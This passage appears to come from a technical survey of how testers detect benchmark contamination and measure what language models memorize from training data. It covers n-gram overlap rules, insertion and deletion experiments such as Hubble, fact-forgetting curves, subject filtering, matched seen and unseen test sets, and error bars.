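Developers search the training data for benchmark items and try to remove them before training, and testers can use the same search to clean an unseen set. *K2-Horizon* describes a current tool that splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, then searches the training documents for their hashed n-grams. Rare n-grams count for more than common ones, and short items have to match more closely than long ones. Its default n-gram length for questions is five tokens, but the K2 Team raised this to eight to require a longer overlap.

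Other developers have drawn the line in very different places.

| Model | Rule for overlap between a test item and the training data |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | One shared run of 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark |
| GPT-4 | A search for three random 50-character strings from the item |
| PaLM | At least 70% of the item's 8-grams occur in the training data |
| Llama 2 | The share of the item's tokens that lie in shared runs of more than ten tokens, sorted into four bands |

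Xu and colleagues cut each item into 50-character strings and search the corpus for each string. They call the item clean if fewer than 20% of its strings occur there, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious otherwise. Because studies use such different rules, "5% contaminated" can mean very different things, and *Excess Separability* warns against comparing studies that use different values of *n*.

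The museum question shows how such searches miss exposure. "In what kind of building did the Harrow Lane Lamp Museum open?" has twelve words, so a rule that requires a shared run of 13 words can never flag it. The question contains five 8-word runs, but an 8-word rule would find none of them on the museum's own page, which has the words "opened in 1987 in a former herring cannery". Both searches would miss the question although the page contains the answer. Translation and paraphrase cause the same kind of miss. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filters on the duplicates they had found. The best removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

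False alarms in contamination checks come mainly from stock phrases. *CIDR* (2026) removed 907 files from its code collection because they shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark solution, and 380 of them matched a single exercise whose solution is a common way of splitting a list. To limit such false alarms, *daVinci-Prover* (2026) automatically confirms a match on a formal theorem only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. Even long matches may come from shared passages rather than leaked answers, as *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports for the three most affected of twelve benchmarks.

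Developers can tolerate false alarms because they lose only a few documents. When a tester cleans an unseen set, false alarms remove items the model has not seen, and these tend to have ordinary wording. If they are also easier than the rest, the unseen score falls and the gap between the seen and unseen scores widens. A miss leaves a seen item in the set and narrows the gap. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

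### Which overlap measure works best?

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared four measures of contamination in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, using 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. They judged each measure by its estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items the measure marks as clean. If the flagged items gave the model an advantage, it should score lower on the clean items.

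The best measure was the longest match, which is the share of an item covered by the longest run of text it shares with the corpus. It detected a significant gain in 54 of the 91 pairs of model and benchmark, while the other three measures detected one in 33 to 37. Those three add up all the matching pieces of an item, even if the pieces come from unrelated documents. A mathematics problem can therefore get a high score from fragments such as "to make every square inch of the", which have nothing to do with its solution.

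Singh and colleagues also found that requiring matching runs longer than eight tokens misses many relevant items. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 67.9% of items had overlap at eight tokens and 33.8% at ten. The largest Llama model also did better on the items found only at eight. Ignoring matches that occurred only once in the corpus made the results worse too. The best threshold differed between benchmarks and sometimes between models, so they recommend choosing it separately for each pair of benchmark and model.

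Singh and colleagues estimate that contamination raised the largest Llama model's scores by about 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. However, items that resemble web text may be easier anyway. Singh and colleagues also chose the measures and thresholds that made the difference in accuracy between all items and clean items stand out, which tends to exaggerate it. Their estimates are therefore evidence that overlap and accuracy are correlated, but don't show how much of the accuracy came from exposure.

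Equal scores on clean and overlapping items also don't show that contamination had no effect. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 2's rule to divide SQuAD into bands, then tested a model that had trained on every question and answer. It scored 9.9 on the clean band and 10.2 on the dirty one. But they report the same overlap percentages for this model as for the one trained without the leaked copies, so the rule was evidently applied without counting those copies. Because all the bands had leaked equally, comparing them could not have revealed the leak. In another experiment, they removed between 3% and more than 20% of the training tokens as contaminated under various n-gram rules, and found no consistent effect on scores.

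For a memorization test, it makes sense to use different rules for labeling items as seen and unseen. An item should count as seen only if a document states both the question's subject and its answer, and as unseen only if a permissive search, matching runs of eight tokens or fewer, finds nothing relevant. The tester can leave out items that meet neither rule, and should report how many this removed from each set.

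Language models can help with the doubtful cases. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that shortlists possible matches by shared n-grams and similar meaning. A language model then classifies each match as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method or only similar in style. This can catch rewordings that an n-gram search misses, if they reach the shortlist. The developers remove only samples that the language model rates as severely contaminated, which may be too lenient for a test set meant to be unseen.

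### Errors that come from the questions

Even a perfect search can't correct a question about something that isn't in its source passage. When a language model writes questions from a passage, it may add facts from its own training. Given the museum page, it might ask who patented a certain type of oil lamp, even though the page doesn't say. The tester would then record the fact as seen because the question came from a seen page.

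The effect depends on where else the fact occurs. If it is missing from the corpus, the model has nothing to recall, and the seen score falls. If it is common knowledge, the model may answer correctly without having learned anything from the page, and the seen score rises. In an unseen set of recent news, the writer may add older background that the model learned in training, which raises the unseen score. A tester can prevent much of this by requiring the writer to quote the sentence that supports each answer, and checking that the sentence is in the passage and supports the answer.

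Filters that discard every item a model answers correctly, like the one in *LUMOS*, cause a larger error. They remove leaked items, but also lucky guesses and correct inferences, which should count toward the unseen score. The table shows how several errors would change the measured scores of the model whose true scores are 80% and 40%.

| Error | Seen score | Unseen score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
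| None | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| A fifth of the unseen items were seen | 80% | 48% | 32 points |
| A tenth of the seen questions ask about facts missing from the corpus | 76% | 40% | 36 points |
| A filter removes half of the correctly answered unseen items | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| A fifth of the unseen items were seen, and the filter then removes half of the correct ones | 80% | 32% | 48 points |

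The last row shows why the filter is a poor remedy for leaks. Among 1,000 supposedly unseen items, the model answers 480 correctly, of which 160 were leaked and 320 were not. If the filter removes half of each group, it discards 80 leaked items and 160 that the model had answered without exposure. The share of leaked items in the set falls only from 20% to 16%, while the gap goes from too small to too large. Searching the corpus for each correctly answered item is slower, but it removes the leaked items without discarding those the model guessed.

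Several of these errors can occur together and partly cancel out, so a plausible gap does not prove that the test is clean. Differences in topic and date between the two sets can also make the gap larger or smaller.

### Why the set cannot rank models

If two models were trained on the same public corpus, a higher score on questions drawn from it doesn't show which model is more capable, because the score mixes ability with recall. Suppose model A could answer 50% of the questions without having seen the source pages, and recalls the answers to a fifth of the rest. It scores 60%. Model B could answer only 40% without having seen the pages, but recalls the answers to half of the rest, so it scores 70% despite being less capable.

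A tester cannot correct the ranking by subtracting the same amount from every score, because some models gain more than others from overlap between the test and their training data. Singh and colleagues found that larger models gained more than smaller ones in about half of their comparisons. Smaller Llama models gained more on some benchmarks that the largest ones had nearly mastered. Models trained on different corpora are also hard to compare, since each may have seen a different part of the test.

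Testers can still use the set to compare how much several models remember, if the models trained on the same text the same number of times, as the Pythia models of different sizes did. To rank models by ability, testers need questions that none of the models trained on. Even then, models trained on reworded versions of similar questions will have an advantage. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related benchmark, because a gain on only one of the two suggests that the model has learned the test rather than the wider skill.

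### What to publish with the set

Other researchers can check the labels only if they can repeat the search. For the museum question, the published record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry for the museum question |
|---|---|
| Source | Document identifier, and the positions where the supporting sentence begins and ends |
| Counts | 40 documents name the museum, 6 of these also contain "herring cannery", and 4 state the fact, with the number of distinct wordings |
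| Data searched | Corpus version, training stages included, and any data that the tester could not search |
| Search rule | Exact search strings, treatment of capitals and punctuation, length of n-gram, and threshold |
| Overlap | Longest shared run for the question and for the answer, even if below the threshold |
| Human check | Number of matches that a person read, and number rejected |

Contamination figures depend on which data was searched. *K2-Horizon*, for example, states that its published figures leave out the Arabic corpus and the reasoning data for fine-tuning, because matches were still being removed from both.

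Overlap statistics should describe the test items, because even a tiny share of the corpus can contain half of a small test. *FLUX* (2026) reports that 243 of about 62 million documents overlapped with benchmarks and calls this rate negligible, but those documents affected 517 test items. The effect on a benchmark's score depends on what share of its questions were affected. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) more usefully gives the overlap for each benchmark separately. Its developers also trained models with and without the flagged documents and found no consistent difference. This is good evidence that the flagged documents had little effect on the scores, but it doesn't measure the effect of documents that the search missed.

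It also helps to say whether published figures are likely to be too high or too low. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) flagged any document that shared a run of 13 words with a test item. It describes its counts as upper bounds on leakage because many of these matches are only partial, but acknowledges that the search misses paraphrases. The counts are therefore upper bounds only on word-for-word leakage. A tester comparing seen and unseen items can report the gap under both a strict and a permissive threshold to show how much the choice of rule matters.

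Later web crawls may also collect a test set once it is published. A question absent from OLMo 3's training data may appear in its successor's, so each label should state the model, the corpus version and the date of the search.

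## What is gained by adding text to the training data or removing it?

In a finished corpus, the texts with the most copies, such as software licences, are often also the easiest to predict. If a model recites one, testers can estimate how much the copies contributed by comparing it with texts the model has not seen, but only if those texts are equally predictable, which testers can rarely confirm.

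Researchers who train their own models can choose at random which texts go into the training data. Suppose they write 2,000 pages about invented museums and insert a random half of them. Some pages will be easier to predict than others, but each is equally likely to be inserted or left out. If the model correctly completes 40% of sentences from the inserted pages and 10% of sentences from the pages left out, insertion accounts for the 30-point gap, apart from chance differences between the halves, which shrink as the number of pages grows.

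The same comparison works for any number of copies *k*:

effect of *k* copies = average *S* (texts inserted *k* times) − average *S* (texts inserted 0 times),

where *S* is the model's score on a text. Unlike counterfactual memorization, which requires many models, random insertion needs only one because it averages over many passages. The result therefore applies to the group, and a tester still can't say whether the model memorized or guessed one particular page.

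### Hubble

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied this design to eight main models in *HUBBLE*. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. Each combination of model size and token count has a "standard" version, trained on the web text alone, and a "perturbed" version, trained the same way but with extra texts inserted.

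| Subject | Inserted texts | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Passages from popular and unpopular old books and from recent Wikipedia articles; one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases | Probability of the passage, exact continuation, preference for the inserted paraphrase |
| Privacy | Invented biographies, openings of European court cases, chats under random usernames | Recovery of personal details, matching of usernames to personalities |
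| Benchmarks | PopQA, WinoGrande, MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, ELLie and MUNCH | Accuracy, or probability of the inserted text |

Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using only 0, 1, 16 and 256 for the smaller sets. They put each copy between two ordinary documents. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The perturbed models did about as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks.

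A text assigned zero copies is unseen only if the web data doesn't already contain it. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the corpus with infini-gram and removed 7,540 documents (less than 0.002% of the total) that matched the texts they planned to insert. When a very short text matched, they dropped the text and kept the documents, because the match might mean little. The search looked for exact wording, so some paraphrases probably remain. This matters less than it would in an ordinary unseen set, because random assignment should spread the paraphrases evenly across the groups.

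The standard models are a check on the lottery. They trained on none of the inserted texts, so they should not be able to tell texts assigned many copies from texts assigned none. The table gives the AUC for the biographies, computed from the probability the model assigns to each text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. All three models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies assigned | 8 billion, standard | 8 billion, perturbed | 1 billion, perturbed |
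|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.538 | 0.506 |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.652 | 0.557 |
| 16 | 0.519 | 0.897 | 0.696 |
| 64 | 0.486 | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| 256 | 0.516 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The standard model stays close to 0.5 in every row, so the rise in the perturbed models comes from the copies rather than from the texts themselves. A single copy is barely detectable even in the larger model. This fits the near-random results that Wang and colleagues reported for ordinary chunks of training text in Pythia and OLMo.

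### Dilution and timing

The models trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens received the same inserted texts the same number of times, but the longer training put more unrelated text between the copies. At a given number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every test than the one trained on 100 billion, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. Frequency bands from one corpus therefore don't apply to another, because a model can memorize a text more strongly from 16 copies in a small corpus than from 16 copies in a large one.

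To study timing, they trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The finished model showed no memorization of texts inserted in the first quarter, but it memorized those inserted in the last quarter more than the ordinary perturbed model did, which had received the same copies spread across the whole run. In saved checkpoints, the scores rise while the copies arrive and fall once they stop. Since timing can decide the result, it is worth recording the positions of the copies as well as their number when a corpus has a published training order.

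Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training so that the model forgets it. The timing runs support this for their smallest models, but "forgotten" here means that a few basic tests did not detect the text. Wei and colleagues describe these tests as lower bounds on what a model has stored.

Their results for Wikipedia passages show how much a conclusion can depend on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a passage were enough to raise its probability by a statistically significant amount, but exact continuation showed no difference until 16 copies.

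### Biographies and benchmark questions

Each invented biography gives a person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a long random identifier. Wei and colleagues tried to recover one detail at a time, varying how much of the biography the prompt included. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens got close to 100% right after only 16 copies when given most of the biography, but did much worse when given only the name.

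Some details were also easier to recover than others. The model could produce the random identifier after reading the rest of the biography. Given only the name, it could pick the right identifier from a list but not produce it. Even the standard models could often name the nationality, since a person's name is a strong clue to it. Comparing inserted biographies with ones that were not inserted removes the effect of such clues.

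The perturbed models gave higher probabilities than the standard models to biographies that neither had seen, because the perturbed models had learned the template from other biographies. Comparing inserted with uninserted biographies within a perturbed model therefore measures memory of particular people, while comparing a perturbed model with a standard one also measures familiarity with the template.

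Wei and colleagues then trained models on reworded biographies instead of exact copies. When the prompt supplied everything except one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 100% after exact copies. When the biography had been inserted many times and the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on rewordings did better. This agrees with the Alice AI Team's finding that several wordings teach a fact better than repeating one wording. But the advantage depended on model size and on the form of the question. The 1-billion-parameter version could not produce the details in its own words.

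In Hubble's models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. Inserting some of a benchmark's questions mostly did not help with the others, whereas the models of Palavalli and colleagues and of Spiesberger and colleagues improved on questions they had not been trained on. A likely reason is that those models were trained on the material in concentrated form, at the end of pre-training or during fine-tuning, while Hubble's questions were scattered through 100 billion tokens or more of web text.

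Training on WinoGrande questions could even lower accuracy. The benchmark asks which of two things a sentence refers to, and every sentence has a near-identical twin with the opposite answer. Models trained with some of these sentences inserted did worse on the twins than on unrelated sentences, apparently because they had memorized an answer along with wording that the twin shares. When Wei and colleagues inserted questions in multiple-choice form and tested the models on them as sentences to complete, accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose. A tester who found low scores in the new format might wrongly conclude that the questions were not in the training data.

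Random assignment can also fail if the items are related. In ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, groups of questions share the same first sentence. Wei and colleagues assigned copies to each question separately, so a question with zero copies often had a sibling with 16 or more. The standard models scored near zero on ELLie, but the perturbed models got more than half of the supposedly unseen questions right. Wei and colleagues therefore ruled ELLie out for studying dilution. Anyone who draws several questions from one page should assign them as a group.

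Hubble's inserted texts cover copyright, privacy and benchmark contamination. They don't include a set of harmful requests, hostile comments or dangerous procedures, so the only safety-sensitive prompts for which Hubble provides randomized evidence are those about personal data.

### Invented events

Real facts tend to appear in many documents, so it is difficult to withhold one from a model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts. They had GPT-4o sketch 100 fictional events and expand each sketch into a list of people, places and details. GPT-4o then wrote documents about each event in the form of news, blog posts, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and social media posts. The researchers continued training Llama and Gemma base models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% web text.

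In tests of verbatim memorization, the models almost never reproduced the last 50 tokens of a document they had not trained on, at any point in training. The strongest models could reproduce the endings of documents they had trained on enough times.

The results for factual memorization were much harder to interpret. In one experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on documents covering two-thirds of the events and left out the documents covering the rest. They then tested the model with four-option questions about both groups of events.

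| Questions about | Number of questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events kept out | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on events covered in the model's training data and by 12.9 points on events that were not. The half-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

The answer options explain part of the improvement. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of the questions, even where it made no sense, and at first the model often chose it. Learning to reject it accounted for 26% of the questions the model newly got right in the trained group and 30% in the other group. The invented documents may also resemble one another more than Kirchenbauer and colleagues intended, though they looked for shared names and words that might explain the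 improvement on the unseen events and found nothing distinctive.

The model may have learned some facts, since training on some documents about every event improved its predictions of other documents about those events slightly more than training on unrelated events did. But the experiment shows that inventing the facts is not enough to isolate factual memory. The test also needs invented facts that the model never saw, in documents and questions of the same style.

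### How a fact fades between exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues followed single facts through training. They resumed training the first OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from saved checkpoints on the original data. Every 100 steps they replaced a little of that data with invented passages. Some passages appeared ten times in identical wording, some ten times in different wordings, and some only once.

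Chang and colleagues wrote 15 test sentences for each passage, 1,800 in all, each ending in a short phrase for the model to predict. A third came directly from the passage, a third paraphrased it, and a third required combining several of its statements. After each training step, they recorded the log probability the model assigned to that phrase.

The score jumped after each exposure to a passage, then declined until the next exposure. The jump was largest for the original sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. Identical copies produced larger jumps than rewordings, but the model forgot them faster. By step 2,000, about a thousand steps after the last exposure, identical copies and rewordings had produced similar gains.

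To describe the forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated *R*, the share of the total gain that remained *t* steps after the last peak. They found that between two times *t*₁ and *t*₂,

change in *R* ≈ −*a* × log(*t*₂ / *t*₁),

where a larger *a* means faster forgetting. The model therefore loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. They call this a power law, since a log probability that falls in this way corresponds to a probability that falls as a power of time. For the 7-billion-parameter model halfway through the checkpoints tested, *a* was 0.25 for original sentences after identical copies and 0.21 after rewordings.

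If a fact comes up again before the model has lost the previous gain, the gains accumulate until the model can state the fact. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval at which this works the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why models know so little about obscure subjects. Hubble's dilution and timing results fit this account, as does the Alice AI Team's experience that useful pages stopped helping once they had become a small part of a much larger corpus. But Chang and colleagues extrapolated the threshold from fitted lines, and they expect it to differ between facts, partly because related facts in the corpus can reinforce one another.

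The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. Surprisingly, checkpoints already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than those trained on 170 billion. This suggests that testers with small budgets can insert text into an early checkpoint to reasonably estimate how much a later one would gain.

### Deleting the sentences that state a fact

Inserting text works only for facts that the corpus lacks. To find out where a model learned a real fact, researchers can delete the sentences that state it, train a second model and ask both models the same question. The second model's answer serves as the baseline, so researchers don't need to find an unseen question of equal difficulty.

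In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small GPT-2-type models. They used BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". For each fact, the model has to rank the right answer above all the alternatives, of which there are about 30 on average, in all three wordings. They compared only facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the training text.

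For each such fact the first model knew, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence containing both names. They also deleted sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name occurred at least 30,000 times. Removing every mention of France, for instance, would have changed the whole corpus. They did this separately for English Wikipedia and a sample of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the reported percentages.

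| | Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Facts compared | 601 | 3,221 |
| Accuracy before deletion | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after deletion | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts only the first model knew | 52 | 261 |
| All facts the first model knew | 113 | 660 |
| Facts only the second model knew | 30 | 158 |

Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 points after the deletion because gains partly offset the losses. The second models had lost between 40% and 46% of the facts that the first ones knew, and had gained others. Some of the gains are a side effect of ranking fixed options. With sentences about Warsaw gone, the model ranks Warsaw lower as a wrong answer to other questions about capitals, so Prague can come first for the Czech Republic.

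Even the losses may not all come from the deletions. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on each version of the data and used a different text order for each model in a pair. Two models trained on identical text might also differ on some facts. Training a third model after deleting the same number of random sentences would show how many such differences to expect.

More than half of the known facts survived the deletion. The search for names may have missed some sentences that state them, and the model may have inferred other answers from related facts or favoured a common answer, such as a large country. A fact's survival is therefore weak evidence that the model had not learned it from the deleted sentences, because the model could have learned it in more than one way.

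Deletion worked much better for one grammatical pattern. Removing sentences that used words such as "anymore" in their usual negative contexts lowered accuracy on 100 test pairs from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The pattern depends on a small set of words that a program can find, while a fact can be spread across text that never states it.

Retraining a model for every question is impractical, so researchers have developed influence functions, which estimate from a single trained model how its predictions would change without a given training example. Sindlinger and colleagues checked three versions against their deletion experiments. For the Wikipedia model, one of the more reliable versions gave its highest rankings mostly to indirect evidence. Of the ten sentences it rated most influential for each fact, an average of 19% mentioned both names and 66% mentioned only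 one. The sentences with one name may be real influences, since single names are far more common than pairs, but a tester could not tell from the list which document the model learned a fact from.

### Filtering out a whole subject

Developers who want a model to lack dangerous knowledge remove entire subjects from its training data, which leaves much less text from which the model could infer that knowledge. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of a pre-training corpus. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered data.

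O'Brien and colleagues' main test was a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. A model could answer some of them without knowing any biology, for example by choosing the longest option. Such questions would keep a filtered model's score up and make the filter look less effective than it was. They therefore screened out questions open to such shortcuts, and also used a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the options side by side.

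The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on hazardous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. They were also slow to learn the missing material, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. This suggests that they lacked the knowledge, whereas a model that only refuses to answer may still have it. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when the prompt supplied it.

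The filter selected documents by subject, so the experiment measures the effect of removing a subject and can't show what any one document contributed. The filter also changed the rest of the training data slightly, since a filter for dangerous biology inevitably removes some harmless biology.

### Cost, scale and artificial text

Hubble took about 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s. Training one 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 of those hours, or five days on 64 GPUs, and a 1-billion-parameter model took 1,130. The deletion experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues took far less time, 1,730 hours including failed runs, but only because the models were tiny. Resuming from an existing checkpoint, as Chang and colleagues did, avoids most of the computation.

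The expense of training matters less to anyone who can reuse existing results. Wei and colleagues released their models along with every inserted text and its number of copies. A tester can write new prompts about those texts, such as a paraphrased request for a detail in a biography, and the random assignment will still be valid. Testing harmful requests would require new training. For example, a team could resume training an OLMo checkpoint with hostile comments about invented people added to the data.

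Scale is a more serious problem. Hubble's longest runs used 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The same number of copies would be a much smaller share of the larger training set, so the number Hubble needed can't be applied directly to a model trained on that much text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues likewise leave open whether their invented documents would have a visible effect at 0.0005% of the training text instead of 5%. More copies, larger models and later exposure all increased memorization, and the direction of these effects is probably more reliable than their size.

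Inserted text can also be unlike anything in a real corpus. One passage from Chang and colleagues describes the fortieth government of Mars. A model might learn it unusually fast because its names are distinctive, or unusually slowly because nothing else in the corpus supports it. Hubble's biographies follow a fixed template, and the deduplication that many developers apply would not leave 256 identical copies in place. However, Hubble's book passages and court cases are ordinary writing, and AUC rises with the number of copies for the book passages just as it does for the biographies, so the template can't fully explain the rise.

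## How can results be compared across the three kinds of prompt?

A tester can't tell which of the three kinds of text a model memorizes best just by comparing how much of each seen set it reproduces, because the sets also differ in ways that have little to do with what the prompts ask for. For example, a model might reproduce 6% of the seen instruction passages, 3% of the seen safety-sensitive ones and 2% of the seen factual ones without memorizing instructions best.

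### Why raw rates mislead

Length strongly affects the rate, and a factual answer may be two words long while a response to an instruction may fill a page. Cooper and colleagues found far fewer exact matches with 50-token continuations than with 10-token ones. But a longer test doesn't always give a lower rate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average rate of 1.13% for the largest Llama 3 at a length setting of 50, and 3.91% at 1,000.

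Repetition can matter even more, as it did in Comma's prefix test. An instruction collection repeated several times in training could therefore look more memorable than forum comments included only once.

Some text is also easy to predict from context alone. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of such text that a model continued perfectly, including a list of consecutive dates and "lorem ipsum" repeated many times. Numbered steps and stock phrases resemble these examples more than a private telephone number does.

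Differences in the source of the text can look like differences in how well a model remembers each stage of training. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 membership inference attacks on OLMo 2, using text from its pre-training, midtraining and post-training data. Among the more successful attacks, the average AUC was 0.58 for pre-training text, 0.75 for midtraining text and 0.65 for post-training text. Three sets of purpose-built mathematics problems accounted for most of the difference. Without them, the averages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55.

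The number of copies did not explain why these problems were easier to detect. One of the three sets scored 0.74 with each problem occurring only 1.5 times on average, while web pages that occurred nine times scored 0.62. Mathematics from forums and web pages was also no easier to detect than other text. A tester whose instruction prompts included many such problems might wrongly attribute the result to the instruction format.

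Finally, the usual scores have different scales. Random guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions and close to nothing on exact continuations, and a toxicity rate depends on the classifier's cutoff. Ye and colleagues warn that values from different metrics are not directly comparable, so they also rank their test conditions under each metric and compare the ranks. Ranks remove the units but hide the size of the differences, so a condition can drop ten places over a small difference in score if ten scores lie close together.

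### Matching the seen and unseen items

Subtracting the unseen rate from the seen rate removes much of this distortion if the two sets within each category differ only in exposure. Ye and colleagues' results on mathematics problems show what happens when the sets differ in other ways. The table uses scores for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after reinforcement learning, counting the problems it solved in one attempt. OLMo 2's data included the training problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

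| Seen problems | Unseen problems | Seen minus unseen |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training problems, 80.2% | GSM8K test problems, 74.3% | 5.9 points |
| GSM8K training problems, 80.2% | GSM1K, a separate set in the same style, 66.6% | 13.6 points |
| MetaMath, 66.6% | GSM8K test problems, 74.3% | −7.7 points |

Exposure appears to help a little, help a lot or do harm, depending on which two sets are compared. Ye and colleagues reasonably use comparisons like the last one to argue that difficulty matters more than exposure in reasoning tasks. Only the top row comes close to a fair measure of the effect of exposure, because both of its sets come from the same collection.

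Shi and colleagues give the most detailed procedure for building matched sets. For each type of text, they took these steps:

1. They took unseen candidates from the same source as the training data, either from a held-out split or from the part that the developers had not used.
2. If the developers had selected text by quality, they took unseen items from just below the cutoff and seen items from just above it. OLMo 2's web pages, for example, had to score at least 0.01811 on a quality classifier. The unseen pages averaged 0.01809 and the seen ones 0.01811.
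3. They discarded any unseen candidate if 20% or more of its 13-grams occurred in the training data.
4. They searched for a group of seen items that resembled the unseen ones in vocabulary and, where possible, in date. The two groups had to contain the same number of items and almost the same number of tokens. The search program improves its selection step by step but occasionally accepts a worse one, so that it doesn't get stuck.

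They then ran a blind classifier on each pair of sets. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every type of text, so the words alone were almost no help in telling the two sets apart.

To test how much the matching mattered, Shi and colleagues also drew seen items at random, matching only the number of items and tokens. This changed the AUC of individual attacks by up to 0.42. On one set of mathematical web pages, it raised the AUC of an attack based on the text's probability by 0.29, but lowered it by 0.31 for a similar attack that also considers how well the text compresses. Since a mismatch can push scores either way, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

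Matching also limits what a tester can study. Shi and colleagues had to leave out Wikipedia because they had no unseen text from it, and scientific papers from arXiv because no candidates passed the overlap filter. They also dropped the FLAN instruction data because they could not match the lengths. A tester who wants factual questions from Wikipedia will have the same problem, and may have to use web pages instead.

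### One shared measure and three separate ones

Comparing results across categories requires a measure of memorization that works the same way in all of them. The measure should use the passages behind the prompts, because the answers range from short facts to long responses. The tester could give a base model 50 tokens from each passage and check whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 20 exactly. A post-trained model would be a poor choice because it may refuse to continue the safety-sensitive passages.

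| Kind of prompt | Passage for the shared test | Behaviour measure | Possible unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Text that states the fact | Share of questions answered correctly | Facts about equally obscure subjects, from pages just below the developers' quality cutoff |
| Instruction-format | The request and its response | Share of responses that follow the request | Forum answers with slightly too few votes to enter the training data |
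| Safety-sensitive | A hostile comment | Share of continuations that readers judge harmful | Equally hostile comments that narrowly failed the developers' filter |

The shared test misses a lot of learning, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models can acquire facts from documents without memorizing the wording. The tester therefore also needs the behaviour measures, with a seen and an unseen score for each. The tester should compare the differences between these scores only within a category. Exposure might add ten correct answers per hundred questions and ten insults per hundred comments, but the two effects wouldn't be equally large in any useful sense.

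Passages in all six sets also need similar lengths and numbers of copies if categories are to be compared on the shared test. If the instruction passages occur 50 times each and the factual ones occur once, the seen-minus-unseen difference will mostly reflect the number of copies. Grouping passages by how often they occur and comparing categories within each group avoids this.

### A worked example

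The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs the shared test on 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen passages in each category, or 6,000 in all.

| Kind of prompt | Seen | Unseen | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-format | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points | 0.97 | 0.1 to 3.9 |
| Safety-sensitive | 3.0% | 0.5% | 2.5 points | 0.58 | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Factual | 2.0% | 0.2% | 1.8 points | 0.46 | 0.9 to 2.7 |

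Instruction passages have the highest raw rate, but the model can produce many of them without having seen them. Safety-sensitive passages therefore have the largest difference between seen and unseen.

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the tester drew a new sample of passages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent items,

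SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and for the difference between two independent results,

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result. For seen instruction passages, the standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000), or 0.75 points. For unseen ones it is 0.62 points, and combining the two gives the 0.97 in the table.

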